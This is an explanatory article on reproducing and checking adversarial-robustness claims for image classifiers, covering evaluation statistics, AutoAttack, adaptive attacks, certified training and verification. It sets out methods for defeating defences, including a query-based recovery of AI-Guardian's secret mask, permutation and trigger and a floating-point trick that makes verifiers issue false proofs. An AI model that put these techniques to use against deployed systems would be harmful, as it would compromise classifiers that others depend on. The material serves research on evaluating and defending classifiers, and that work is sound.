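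Seed variation clearly depends on the defence and on the measure, so a re-implementer has to estimate it for the case at hand. Suppose that $k$ copies have mean accuracy $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, one more run of the same procedure should fall within

$$m \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

about 95% of the time. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for estimating $s$ from only a few runs. It is 2.78 for five copies, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. If five copies average 87.5% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the range is 85.4% to 89.6%, and a published figure of 89% fits. With the same standard deviation from three copies, the range would extend 3.5 points each way. With two copies it would extend almost 11 points, which is too wide to be useful.

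This calculation assumes that the published figure comes from one ordinary run. If it is instead the best of several runs, faithful re-implementations will score lower on average.

### A different attack or a different count

Changing the attack can matter far more than any of these random effects. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, introduced a defence that adds a term to the training loss to limit how quickly the loss can rise near each image. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. These are their results for SOAR and for adversarial training on the same small architecture:

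| Attack | SOAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.06% | 42.86% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 35.94% | 47.84% |
| Targeted PGD variant that compares logits | 18.25% | 38.99% |

If one team tested SOAR with ordinary PGD and another tested a perfect copy with the attack in the last row, their figures would differ by almost 38 points. The same change of attack lowers the figure for adversarial training by only about four points, and the ranking of the two defences reverses. No standard correction can therefore convert results from one attack into results from another.

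Different ways of counting can produce large gaps from identical data. In the distillation experiment, a success rate of 0.45% per attempt could mean that the attack found an adversarial example for 4% of the images, and robust accuracy depends on the percentage of images.

Averages over several attacks have a similar problem. Carlini points out that DEEPSEC's average gave ℓ∞ attacks a weight of 50%, ℓ2 attacks 45% and ℓ0 attacks 5%. Adding another ℓ∞ attack would change the average even if the defence stayed the same.

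For defences that detect and reject adversarial examples, the detection rate means little without the share of clean images wrongly rejected, because a detector that rejects more clean images will usually catch more adversarial examples too. Carlini notes in his draft that the share of clean images wrongly rejected ranged from 1.5% to 9.0% in DEEPSEC's comparison of detectors.

### Careful copies that fell short

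In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to study how robustness grows with computing power. For one of them, they used a training setup from Gowal and colleagues (2021), with a network of 266 million weights and a million synthetic training images. Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. The copy reached 59.92%, 3.66 points lower.

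Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their own training code based on the papers and the released code, and followed a third party's advice on details such as batch normalisation. They rechecked the code, architecture and settings but did not find the cause of the gap. Training a network took more than 16 days on four graphics processors, so they did not repeat runs and had no confidence intervals.

Some explanations can still be ruled out. If both figures come from the usual 10,000 test images, the gap is more than five standard errors, even when the two results are treated as independent. AutoAttack's randomness is negligible. Differences between training runs could plausibly explain the gap only if their standard deviation were about 1.3 points, nearly twice the largest value in the experiments with sparse attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues also used some of the test images to choose when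 to stop training, which should have raised the copy's measured robustness if it had any effect.

The most likely cause is therefore a difference in training. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest the method may be brittle, meaning small changes in the setup reduce its robustness. But an undiscovered mistake in their code would produce the same result, and they accept that an exact match may still be possible.

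Whether 3.66 points matter depends on the original claim. The copy is still far more robust than an undefended network, which Ma and colleagues reported to be less than 1% accurate under PGD. But it would not support a claim to be the most robust network available. The top three CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and colleagues' ranking had accuracies of 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%, so fewer than two points separated first from third.

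Ma and colleagues describe two other failed reproductions on CIFAR-10, of CURE and LLR. CURE trains a network to have a less curved loss around each image, and LLR trains it to have a nearly linear loss there. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce CURE's published results with either the released code or their own. For LLR, they cite an unsuccessful attempt by Yang and colleagues (2020).

The SOAR paper does not give the accuracies that the failed copies of CURE reached, so a reader cannot tell whether the copies fell short by 2 points or by 30. It compares SOAR with the published accuracies under PGD, 36.30% and 41.40% for two CURE networks and 54.24% for LLR. This was fair to the older methods, but it held new ones to figures that nobody had managed to reproduce. Reporting the accuracies of the failed copies would have been more useful, even if the cause of the failure was uncertain.

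### Two attacks on two networks

Reproductions often change the network and the attack at the same time. Suppose a paper reports 90% accuracy under attack, but a re-implementer who runs a new attack on a copy of the network finds 60%. Either the copy is bad or the original attack was too weak. Running both attacks on both networks can show which explanation is right.

All the numbers in this table are invented. Every row begins with the published 90% and ends with the 60% from the reproduction:

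| Situation | Original attack, authors' model | Original attack, copy | New attack, authors' model | New attack, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad copy | 90% | 62% | 88% | 60% |
| Weak original attack | 90% | 89% | 61% | 60% |
| Some of each | 90% | 76% | 74% | 60% |
| New attack works only on the copy | 90% | 89% | 88% | 60% |

If the copy is faulty, it does poorly even under the original attack, while the original model withstands both the original attack and the new one. If the original attack was too weak, the copy matches the published figure under that attack, but the new attack defeats both models.

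The re-implementer can split the 30-point gap between the model and the attack by changing one at a time. In the first row, switching from the original model to the copy lowers measured robustness by 28 points under either attack, so the copy accounts for nearly all of the gap. In the third row, the same switch lowers it by 14 points under either attack, and the attack accounts for the other 16.

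This division doesn't work in the last row, because switching networks lowers accuracy by 1 point under the original attack but by 28 under the new one. The copy may lack some protection that the original attack was too weak to test, or the re-implementer may have tuned the new attack to details of the copy. Retuning the new attack on the original model helps distinguish these explanations.

The test should start with the original attack on the authors' model, which should reproduce the published figure. If the result is 80% instead of 90%, the re-implementer should look for differences in the images, the software, the pixel scale or the definition of success before going on. All four measurements should use the same images to allow paired comparisons. With 1,000 images, differences of one or two points in the table could easily be due to chance, but differences of 14 points could not.

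Reproductions of real defences and attacks usually leave part of this table empty. Carlini and Wagner gave no figure for the original attack on their copy of defensive distillation. Debenedetti and colleagues used AutoAttack, as the original work did, so the network is the likely source of their gap.

If the original model has not been released, the re-implementer can still run the original attack on the copy and compare the result with the published figure. The new attack needs a separate check on a network whose robustness is well established, such as the one from the MNIST challenge, whose lowest accuracy under white-box attack was 88.00%. If the new attack leaves that network at 95% accuracy, it is too weak. If accuracy falls to 40%, the re-implementer should first check that the changed images stay within the perturbation budget of 0.3.

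## If the copy matches the claimed number, is the defence robust?

CROWN-IBP is a training method that makes it easier to prove a network robust. Its inventors reported 96.38% accuracy under attack for an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein (2020) measured 93.96% with stronger attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. At least 93.32% of the test images provably have no adversarial example within the budget. The robust accuracy therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, so the published figure is more than two percentage points too high.

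A faithful copy should reach about 96.4% accuracy under the original attack. A match confirms that this attack fails about as often on the copy as on the original network, but the attack probably also misses about as many adversarial examples. To find out how robust the copy is, a re-implementer needs stronger attacks to lower the upper bound on its robust accuracy and proofs to raise the lower bound.

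### Combining attacks image by image

These invented results for five images show why attacks have to be combined separately for each image:

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | correct | wrong | correct | wrong | correct | 60% |
| Targeted PGD | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | 60% |
| Black-box attack | correct | correct | correct | correct | wrong | 80% |
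| All three | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 20% |

The network's accuracy averages 67% across the three attacks and is 60% under the strongest one, but it withstands all three on only one image in five. The black-box attack is the weakest, yet it is the only one that succeeds on image 5.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks in this way and needs no tuning by the user:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising. It then continues from the best image found so far.
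2. Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn. On MNIST, that covers every wrong digit.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and succeeds if that change is within the budget.
4. Square Attack is a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

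The loss in the second attack is designed to avoid the problem that stopped the early attacks on defensive distillation. In its untargeted form it is

$$\frac{m-z_y}{s_1-s_3}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $m$ is the largest of the other logits, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −400/800, which is still −0.5, so large logits cannot make the gradient vanish. Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network where nearly every gradient entry was exactly zero and ordinary PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better, although it changed none of the network's predictions.

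### Nine MNIST claims, measured again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on nine MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3. They used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the released code. Each row below is a network from a different paper, labelled by its method or its developers. The third column gives the lowest accuracy under any one of the three attacks that use gradients:

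| Network | Reported | Best gradient attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 96.4% | 94.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Interval-bound training | 93.9% | 93.9% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| TRADES | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 97.4% | 94.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 89.6% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
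| Jang and colleagues | 94.6% | 93.6% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Wong and colleagues | 88.8% | 86.3% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All nine reported accuracies fell under AutoAttack, by between one and 64 points. Some of the original papers had tested only part of the test set, which could explain a small drop but not the larger ones. The ranking also changed, with the network from Atzmon and colleagues falling from first to fifth. Jang and colleagues' network had appeared to be five points better than Mądry and colleagues', but it was slightly weaker under AutoAttack. Anyone who rebuilt it and repeated only the original attack could have confirmed an improvement that disappears under AutoAttack.

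Square Attack did better than any gradient attack on eight of the networks, and Croce and Hein do not explain why. One possible reason is the threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST networks. If a filter ignores every pixel below 0.4, a small change to a pixel of 0.2 has no effect. The gradient there is zero, so PGD cannot use it to move the pixel. Raising the pixel by 0.3 would switch the filter on, and Square Attack can find this change because it tries large changes directly.

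Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components, on MNIST and other image collections. They measured lower accuracy than reported for all but one network, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The exception was a network whose developers had tested it using a PGD variant with 200 steps from 180 starting points. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 percentage points higher than they had reported.

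### One network and four years of attacks

The MNIST challenge organised by Mądry and colleagues shows how far many researchers could lower the figure for a single fixed network. Ecosyste.ms' *MNIST Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page, lists the results. The organisers kept the weights secret until October 2017, so the first entrants had to make their adversarial examples on other networks. The best of these attacks left accuracy at 92.76%. The organisers then released the weights and started a second ranking, for white-box attacks. These are some of its entries:

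| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | FGSM | 96.36% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 random starts | 89.62% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The organisers' own attacks had brought accuracy down to 89.62% on the first day. Almost four years of new methods lowered it by a further 1.62 points, and the last record beat the previous one by four images. This slowdown suggests, but doesn't prove, that the robust accuracy is not far below 88%. The organisers scored each submission separately, so combining them image by image might give a lower figure than any single submission did.

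Croce and Hein list the same 89.62% as the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, so they probably tested the challenge network. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 88.50%. If this was the challenge network, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 50 of the 10,000 images.

### How to tell that an attack has failed

Some relationships between results must hold for every classifier, so a re-implementer can catch many failed attacks without designing a new one.

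Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because every image permitted at 0.2 is also permitted at 0.3. A budget of 0.5 gives a stricter test, because the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The network gives this grey image a single label, which is right for at most 1,135 of the 10,000 test images (the number of 1s), so robust accuracy at 0.5 is at most 11.35%. If an attack at this budget leaves accuracy at 40%, then on at least 28.65% of the test images it failed where the grey image would have succeeded.

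Accuracy under attack should not rise when the attack runs for more steps. If it rises from 90% to 92% when the number of steps increases from 40 to 100, the program is probably returning the last image it tried instead of the best one. If accuracy stays the same, the attack may still be missing adversarial examples. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes. The loss soon levelled off, while APGD reached a higher loss in the same number of steps. An evaluation therefore needs to vary the step size and the starting point too.

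An iterated attack should lower accuracy more than a one-step attack on the same network. PGD with one step of 0.3 from the original image is identical to FGSM, so an iterated attack that does worse than FGSM is badly tuned or following misleading gradients. This rule does not apply to images made on another network. In the challenge's black-box stage, FGSM images made on an undefended network lowered accuracy to 96.08%, while PGD images made on the same network lowered it only to 96.81%, probably because PGD had fitted its images more closely to the undefended network.

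A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box result should never be weaker than the best black-box one. The gradient attacks failed this test on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, where Square Attack, a black-box method, lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points more. Those eight networks still had at least 82.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Failing the test shows that an attack is inadequate, but not how far a better one would lower the accuracy.

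Multiplying all the logits by a constant provides another check, because any large change in accuracy under attack must then come from the attack.

Testing with random noise cannot replace a proper attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

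### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

A defence can pass all of these checks and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed for that particular defence. Hardly any papers proposing a defence included adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all had been tested against adaptive attacks in their original papers, yet the researchers circumvented every one and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model. They contacted the developers of all thirteen, and everyone who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

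Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas rather than a random sample, so the result does not mean that every published defence fails. But they chose them before they knew the results and reported on all thirteen.

None of the attacks required a new technique, and all were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Many of those papers had taken an attack that worked against an earlier defence and had not adapted it to the new one. Others had used a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. For example, an attack on a defence with a detector might add a score for fooling the classifier to a score for evading the detector. The image with the highest total might then be one that easily evades the detector but that the classifier still labels correctly.

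An attacker can evade a detector by choosing an ordinary image of another digit and changing the attacked image until the two produce nearly the same values in an inner layer of the network. The later layers, and any detector that uses their values, then have little information to distinguish the attacked image from the ordinary one.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the *k* largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, the values 3.0, 1.9, 4.0 and 2.0 become 3.0, 0, 4.0 and 0. If small changes to the image raise the second value to 3.1, the result is 0, 3.1, 4.0 and 0. The output jumps whenever the set of winners changes, so the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the output for nearby images. The jumps don't remove adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend black-box attacks when gradients are of little use.

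They also found that many defences whose developers added adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training cannot find adversarial examples for the new defence, the network never learns to withstand them.

A re-implementer who repeats a paper's adaptive attack on a copy of the defence also repeats the attack's weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack, which is automatic, as the minimum test for a new defence. The two positions are compatible because an automatic attack can refute a robustness claim even if it can't confirm one.

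*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source tool that screens networks for gradient masking before running computationally intensive attacks. One check tests whether an attack stopped at a point where small steps could still have raised the loss. Another estimates robustness from how clearly the network separates the classes internally, and is about 30 times faster than a full attack.

In tests on CIFAR-10 networks, 92% of the configurations that the tool flagged did have masked gradients. That figure does not measure how many masked configurations the tool missed. The fast estimate ranked networks much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81. If there are no ties, the two methods put about nine in ten pairs of networks in the same order, which is useful for screening but not precise enough to separate networks with similar robustness. The evaluation comes from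 the tool's developer and does not cover MNIST. Talluri also cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks, so AutoAttack's figures are not final either.

### Proving robustness with intervals

A proof of robustness has to cover every permitted image. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

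Take a tiny network with two pixels and two neurons. The pixels are $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=0.2$, and the neurons compute

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-0.9)$$

The classifier is right if the margin $h_1-h_2$ is positive. For the original image it is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

With a budget of 0.1, $x_1$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The first neuron's output is then between 0.4 and 0.8. The second neuron's value before the maximum is between −0.1 and 0.3, so its output is between 0 and 0.3. The margin is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which proves that no permitted change causes an error.

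With a budget of 0.15, the first output can be as low as 0.3 and the second as high as 0.4. The lower bound on the margin is now −0.1, so the proof fails, but this image has no adversarial example within the budget. The first output reaches 0.3 only when $x_1$ is 0.65, and the second reaches 0.4 only when $x_1$ is 0.95, so they cannot reach these values together. IBP includes this impossible combination because it bounds the two neurons separately.

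*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives the general rule for a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$. If the inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The layer's outputs therefore lie between $\mu'-r'$ and $\mu'+r'$, and the maximum with zero applies to each end separately. This costs little more than classifying two images, but the overestimates can accumulate from layer to layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods for training networks with provable robustness.

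### Exact verification

The tiny network can be verified exactly by considering two cases. At a budget of 0.15, the first neuron is always active, meaning that its output is above zero. The second may be active or inactive:

- If the second neuron is inactive, $x_1+x_2$ is at most 0.9 and the margin is $x_1-x_2$. Its smallest value is 0.4, at $x_1=0.65$ and $x_2=0.25$.
- If the second neuron is active, the margin simplifies to $0.9-2x_2$. Its smallest value is 0.2, at $x_2=0.35$.

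The margin is therefore never below 0.2, and the image is robust.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, applied this idea to full-sized MNIST networks. Let $v$ be a neuron's value before the maximum, $h$ its output, and $l$ and $u$ the bounds on $v$. If $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1 represents the two cases:

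$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge v,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le v-l(1-a)$$

The conditions force $h$ to be 0 when $a=0$ and to equal $v$ when $a=1$. All of them are linear once $a$ is fixed. A solver then either finds a permitted image for which a wrong digit has a higher logit than the right one, or proves that no such image exists.

The number of cases can double with every neuron that might be either active or inactive, so exact verification is impractical for many networks. But for a given image, many of the neurons are often fixed in one state. In one MNIST network with 4,804 neurons, trained to make proofs easier, an average of only 121 were undecided at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 undecided neurons and took 136 seconds per image.

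For the first network, Tjeng and colleagues resolved all 10,000 test images. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% and proved the rest robust, which makes the robust accuracy exactly 95.62%. They describe this as the first exact result of its kind for an MNIST classifier. They also obtained exact figures for networks with the same architecture at larger budgets:

| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Verified accuracy, earlier method |
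|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At a budget of 0.1, PGD missed adversarial examples for 27 images. At 0.4 it missed them for 976, almost a tenth of the test set. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example was just within the budget. The earlier method of proof had an even larger error, so a low verified accuracy can reflect a weak verifier instead of a weak network.

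For the adversarially trained network, the solver ran out of time on some images, so it could only establish that robust accuracy was between 92.79% and 95.79%. Verifying a re-implemented version will usually give a range like this, and the range may be much wider at a perturbation size of 0.3.

### Training a network for proof

Networks are easier to verify if the proof is part of their training. In its simplest form, IBP training computes a range for each logit, then calculates the loss with the correct digit's logit at the bottom of its range and every other logit at the top. If the correct logit lies between 2 and 5 and two others lie between −1 and 1 and between 0 and 3, it uses 2, 1 and 3. This loss is at least as high as the true worst-case loss, whereas PGD training uses a loss that may be too low.

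Wide ranges can make training unstable, so the budget usually starts at zero and grows gradually. Newer methods also use losses that may underestimate the worst case. SABR finds an adversarial example with PGD, then computes ranges only for a small region around it. TAPS uses ranges in the first part of the network and PGD in the rest. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. Underestimating the worst case during training does not affect the guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

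Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, re-implemented the leading methods in one library and trained them all with the same architecture. These are some of their MNIST results at a budget of 0.3:

| Training | Clean | Verified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.43% | about 0% | 93.83% |
| IBP | 98.54% | 93.80% | 94.30% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.48% | 93.90% | 94.29% |
| SABR | 98.66% | 93.68% | 94.46% |
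| TAPS | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 93.90% | 94.55% |

The bounds place the IBP network's robust accuracy within a half-point range but barely constrain the PGD network's. The PGD network's "about 0%" means that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. The network may be just as robust as the others, but nobody has proved it. Provable robustness here reduced clean accuracy by slightly less than one point.

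These copies mostly did better than the originals. Verified accuracy rose from the published 93.10% to 93.80% for IBP, and from 92.98% to 93.90% for CROWN-IBP. Mao and colleagues credit better tuning and corrections to faulty batch normalisation, among other changes. The improvements also made the field's progress look smaller. The best newer method led IBP by 0.52 points in the published figures, but TAPS led by only 0.15 points, or 15 test images, in the re-implementations.

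Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, likewise conclude that recent advances are smaller than the literature suggests, especially at larger budgets. They object to comparing each method at a single setting, because most settings trade clean accuracy against verified accuracy, and instead compare the best combinations of the two that each method can reach.

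A better verifier can also raise the verified accuracy of an existing network. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports results for 300 test images and an IBP network trained at a budget of 0.3 but tested at 0.2. A widely used verifier proved 81.67% of the images robust, and a new one proved 83.33%. Accuracy under PGD was 86.00%. The new verifier proved five more images robust and left eight undecided. Published verified accuracies are therefore comparable only if the verifier and its time limit are the same.

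### What a proof does not cover

A robustness proof applies to one set of weights. Even if the original network is 93.8% verified, a copy trained with the same code needs its own proofs because its weights are different. The proofs also cover only the norm and budget they were made for, and only the images the verifier checked. Accuracy on new digits is still an estimate with sampling error, like any other test result.

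Even within these limits, a proof can be wrong, because most verifiers reason as if the network computed with exact numbers. Real computers round after almost every operation, and different programs add the same numbers in different orders. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these tiny errors to defeat the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had developed. Their MNIST network was adversarially trained and had a verified accuracy of 94.63% at a budget of 0.1. The attack had three steps:

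1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just prove it robust. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image that comes closest to causing an error.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, keeping the image within the budget, until rounding errors tip the network into the wrong label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five common ways of computing the convolutional layers. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, including 16 of the 160 on MNIST. Seven of those 16 used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors than the other four methods.

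The experiment refutes the guarantee for individual images, which is the main advantage of a proof over an attack. It does not refute the 94.63%, because the darkened images are not the original test images. On ordinary images the margin is rarely so small, so rounding should have little effect on a reproduction's overall figure.

CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds, was less vulnerable. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it gave no false proofs for those. Jia and Rinard could still make it give a false proof by constructing a network for that purpose, which is a risk for anyone who verifies a network supplied by somebody else.

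Jia and Rinard warn that verifying at 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999 offers no guarantee. A verifier could instead round every bound in the safe direction, provided it also accounts for how the network's own program computes. Another option is to restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed numbers to eliminate rounding errors.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a test suite that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. One response is to prove the verifier correct, as in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, that certifier's lower bound on robust accuracy was only 1.72 percentage points below the accuracy under several attacks.

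A re-implementer who has both proofs and attacks can also use each to check the other. No attack should succeed on an image that the verifier has proved robust. If one does, the verifier is wrong, the attack has exceeded the perturbation budget, or the two programs are testing different networks.

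## If the copy is broken, is the published defence broken?

When somebody breaks a copy of a defence, the defence's inventors can reply, sometimes correctly, that the copy was not the real defence. The faulty versions of adversarial training in the DEEPSEC and Sabre papers did badly, but this is not evidence against adversarial training itself, because the original network is public and anyone can attack it directly.

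This reply is harder to justify for AI-Guardian and Sabre, two defences from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, because Nicholas Carlini did not rely only on copies to break them. He attacked a copy of AI-Guardian first and then the official models. For Sabre he ran the developers' own code, though they still replied that it was not the complete defence.

### AI-Guardian's three secrets

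*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) proposes protecting a classifier with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes a network give a label chosen in advance whenever an image contains a certain trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but here the defender plants one and keeps the trigger secret. The paper reports that this reduced the success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, lowered clean accuracy by 0.9% and increased prediction time by 0.36%.

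The defender chooses three secrets. The mask $M$ has a 0 for every pixel that the trigger overwrites and a 1 for every other pixel. The pattern $Z$ supplies the new values. The permutation $P$ assigns each digit a different label. Stamping the trigger onto an image $x$ gives

$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z$$

The defender trains one network $f$ on two tasks at once. For a plain image it should give the true digit $y$, and for a stamped image it should give $P(y)$. If $P$ turns 3 into 7, the network has to label a plain 3 as "3" and a stamped 3 as "7". The protected classifier stamps each incoming image, runs the network and reverses the permutation:

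$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big)$$

A plain 3 therefore still comes out as a 3. A further round of training on adversarial examples is meant to add robustness.

Under the threat model, the attacker has the network $f$ and its gradients but none of the three secrets. The attacker can also submit images to the protected classifier and see the ten output logits. An adversarial example made for $f$ alone will probably fail, because the stamp changes the image and the network then uses a different set of labels. This protection depends entirely on secrecy, and Zhu and colleagues list the need to keep the trigger secure as a limitation, along with the lack of a theoretical guarantee.

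### From a description to the official models

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) set out to break the AI-Guardian defence and to see whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could write the code for him. He began with the AI-Guardian paper but not the developers' code, so he described the defence to GPT-4 in five steps and asked for a re-implementation using a small convolutional network for MNIST.

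This first copy was rough. Carlini's description left out the training on adversarial examples, and his mask covered only the corners of the image, 16 pixels in all. He also had to make up his own trigger, because the AI-Guardian paper tells users to try different patterns but doesn't define the set to choose from, so no re-implementer could have chosen a new secret the way the original developers did.

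GPT-4's first draft of the training code also contained a mistake. It reversed the permutation in the network's output and then trained that output towards the permuted label, so the two steps cancelled out. A network trained this way would give stamped images their ordinary labels, so there would be no secret permutation to find. The protected classifier would also mislabel every digit that the permutation moves, which a test on clean images would reveal. Carlini later recovered the correct permutation from every model in his experiments, so those models cannot have been trained with this mistake.

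He worked out most of the attack on the copy. An outsider can recover all three of the defence's secrets. The overwritten pixels don't affect the protected classifier, which reveals the mask. Training the network on two labels per digit makes one wrong label unusually easy to reach, which reveals the permutation. An attacker who knows both can estimate the pattern from the logits, then use all three secrets to run an ordinary white-box attack. On MNIST the published method needs 785 queries, one more than the number of pixels.

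Carlini first tried and failed to recover the pattern before the permutation, and his first working method needed hundreds of thousands of queries. He then received the developers' code and weights, and GPT-4 converted the weights to the software library he was using. He developed the version that needs few queries only after that.

To test each step of the attack, Carlini trained 100 models with different secrets, and the attack recovered the mask, the permutation and the pattern perfectly every time. He then ran the complete attack on 100 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. It reduced every model's accuracy to 0% and made each one output the attacker's chosen digit in more than 90% of attempts. On the official models, the attack also reduced accuracy to 0%, and it produced the chosen digit in 92% of attempts. Carlini reports that the developers acknowledged the break.

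### Eight per cent and zero

The same paper also describes the outcome as a fall in robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. If 92% of the targeted attempts succeed, 8% fail, which is presumably where the 8% comes from. The accuracy of 0% is a different measure, of how often the classifier still gives the right digit.

Suppose an attacker alters 100 images of a 4 to make a classifier label them "9". The classifier labels 92 of them "9" and the other eight "7" or "1". The targeted attack has failed on eight images, but accuracy is 0% because the classifier labelled none of the 100 images "4".

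Reporting only "8%" could lead readers to think that some images withstood the attack when none did. The figure to compare with robust accuracy against an untargeted attacker is 0%, and the figure to compare with a paper's targeted success rate is 92%. Neither is directly comparable to the 3.2% reported by Zhu and colleagues unless that figure refers to the same attack goal, budget and set of images.

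### What the copies could show, and what they could not

The retrained models show that the design leaks its secrets. Carlini changed the mask, pattern and permutation each time, so one unlucky choice cannot explain his success. If 3% of models trained this way resisted the attack, the chance of finding none among 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so the true share is probably below 3%.

That calculation applies only to models from Carlini's own training procedure. The official models could have differed in architecture, choice of trigger or additional training on adversarial examples. Any of these differences might have made the secrets harder to recover, so breaking any number of copies without them could not show that the official models were broken too. A successful attack on the official models showed that they were.

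The attack exploits three components that every version of AI-Guardian must have, so its success on the copies makes it implausible that the official models failed only because they were badly trained. With results from the official models alone, their developers could have argued that bad training was to blame and that the next models would hold.

Hiding the logits and returning only a digit would probably not be enough to fix the design. The attack in the paper doesn't cover this different threat model, but Carlini also developed an attack that sends no queries to the protected classifier. He describes it as working well, though less well than the one he published.

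### Published figures that could not be right

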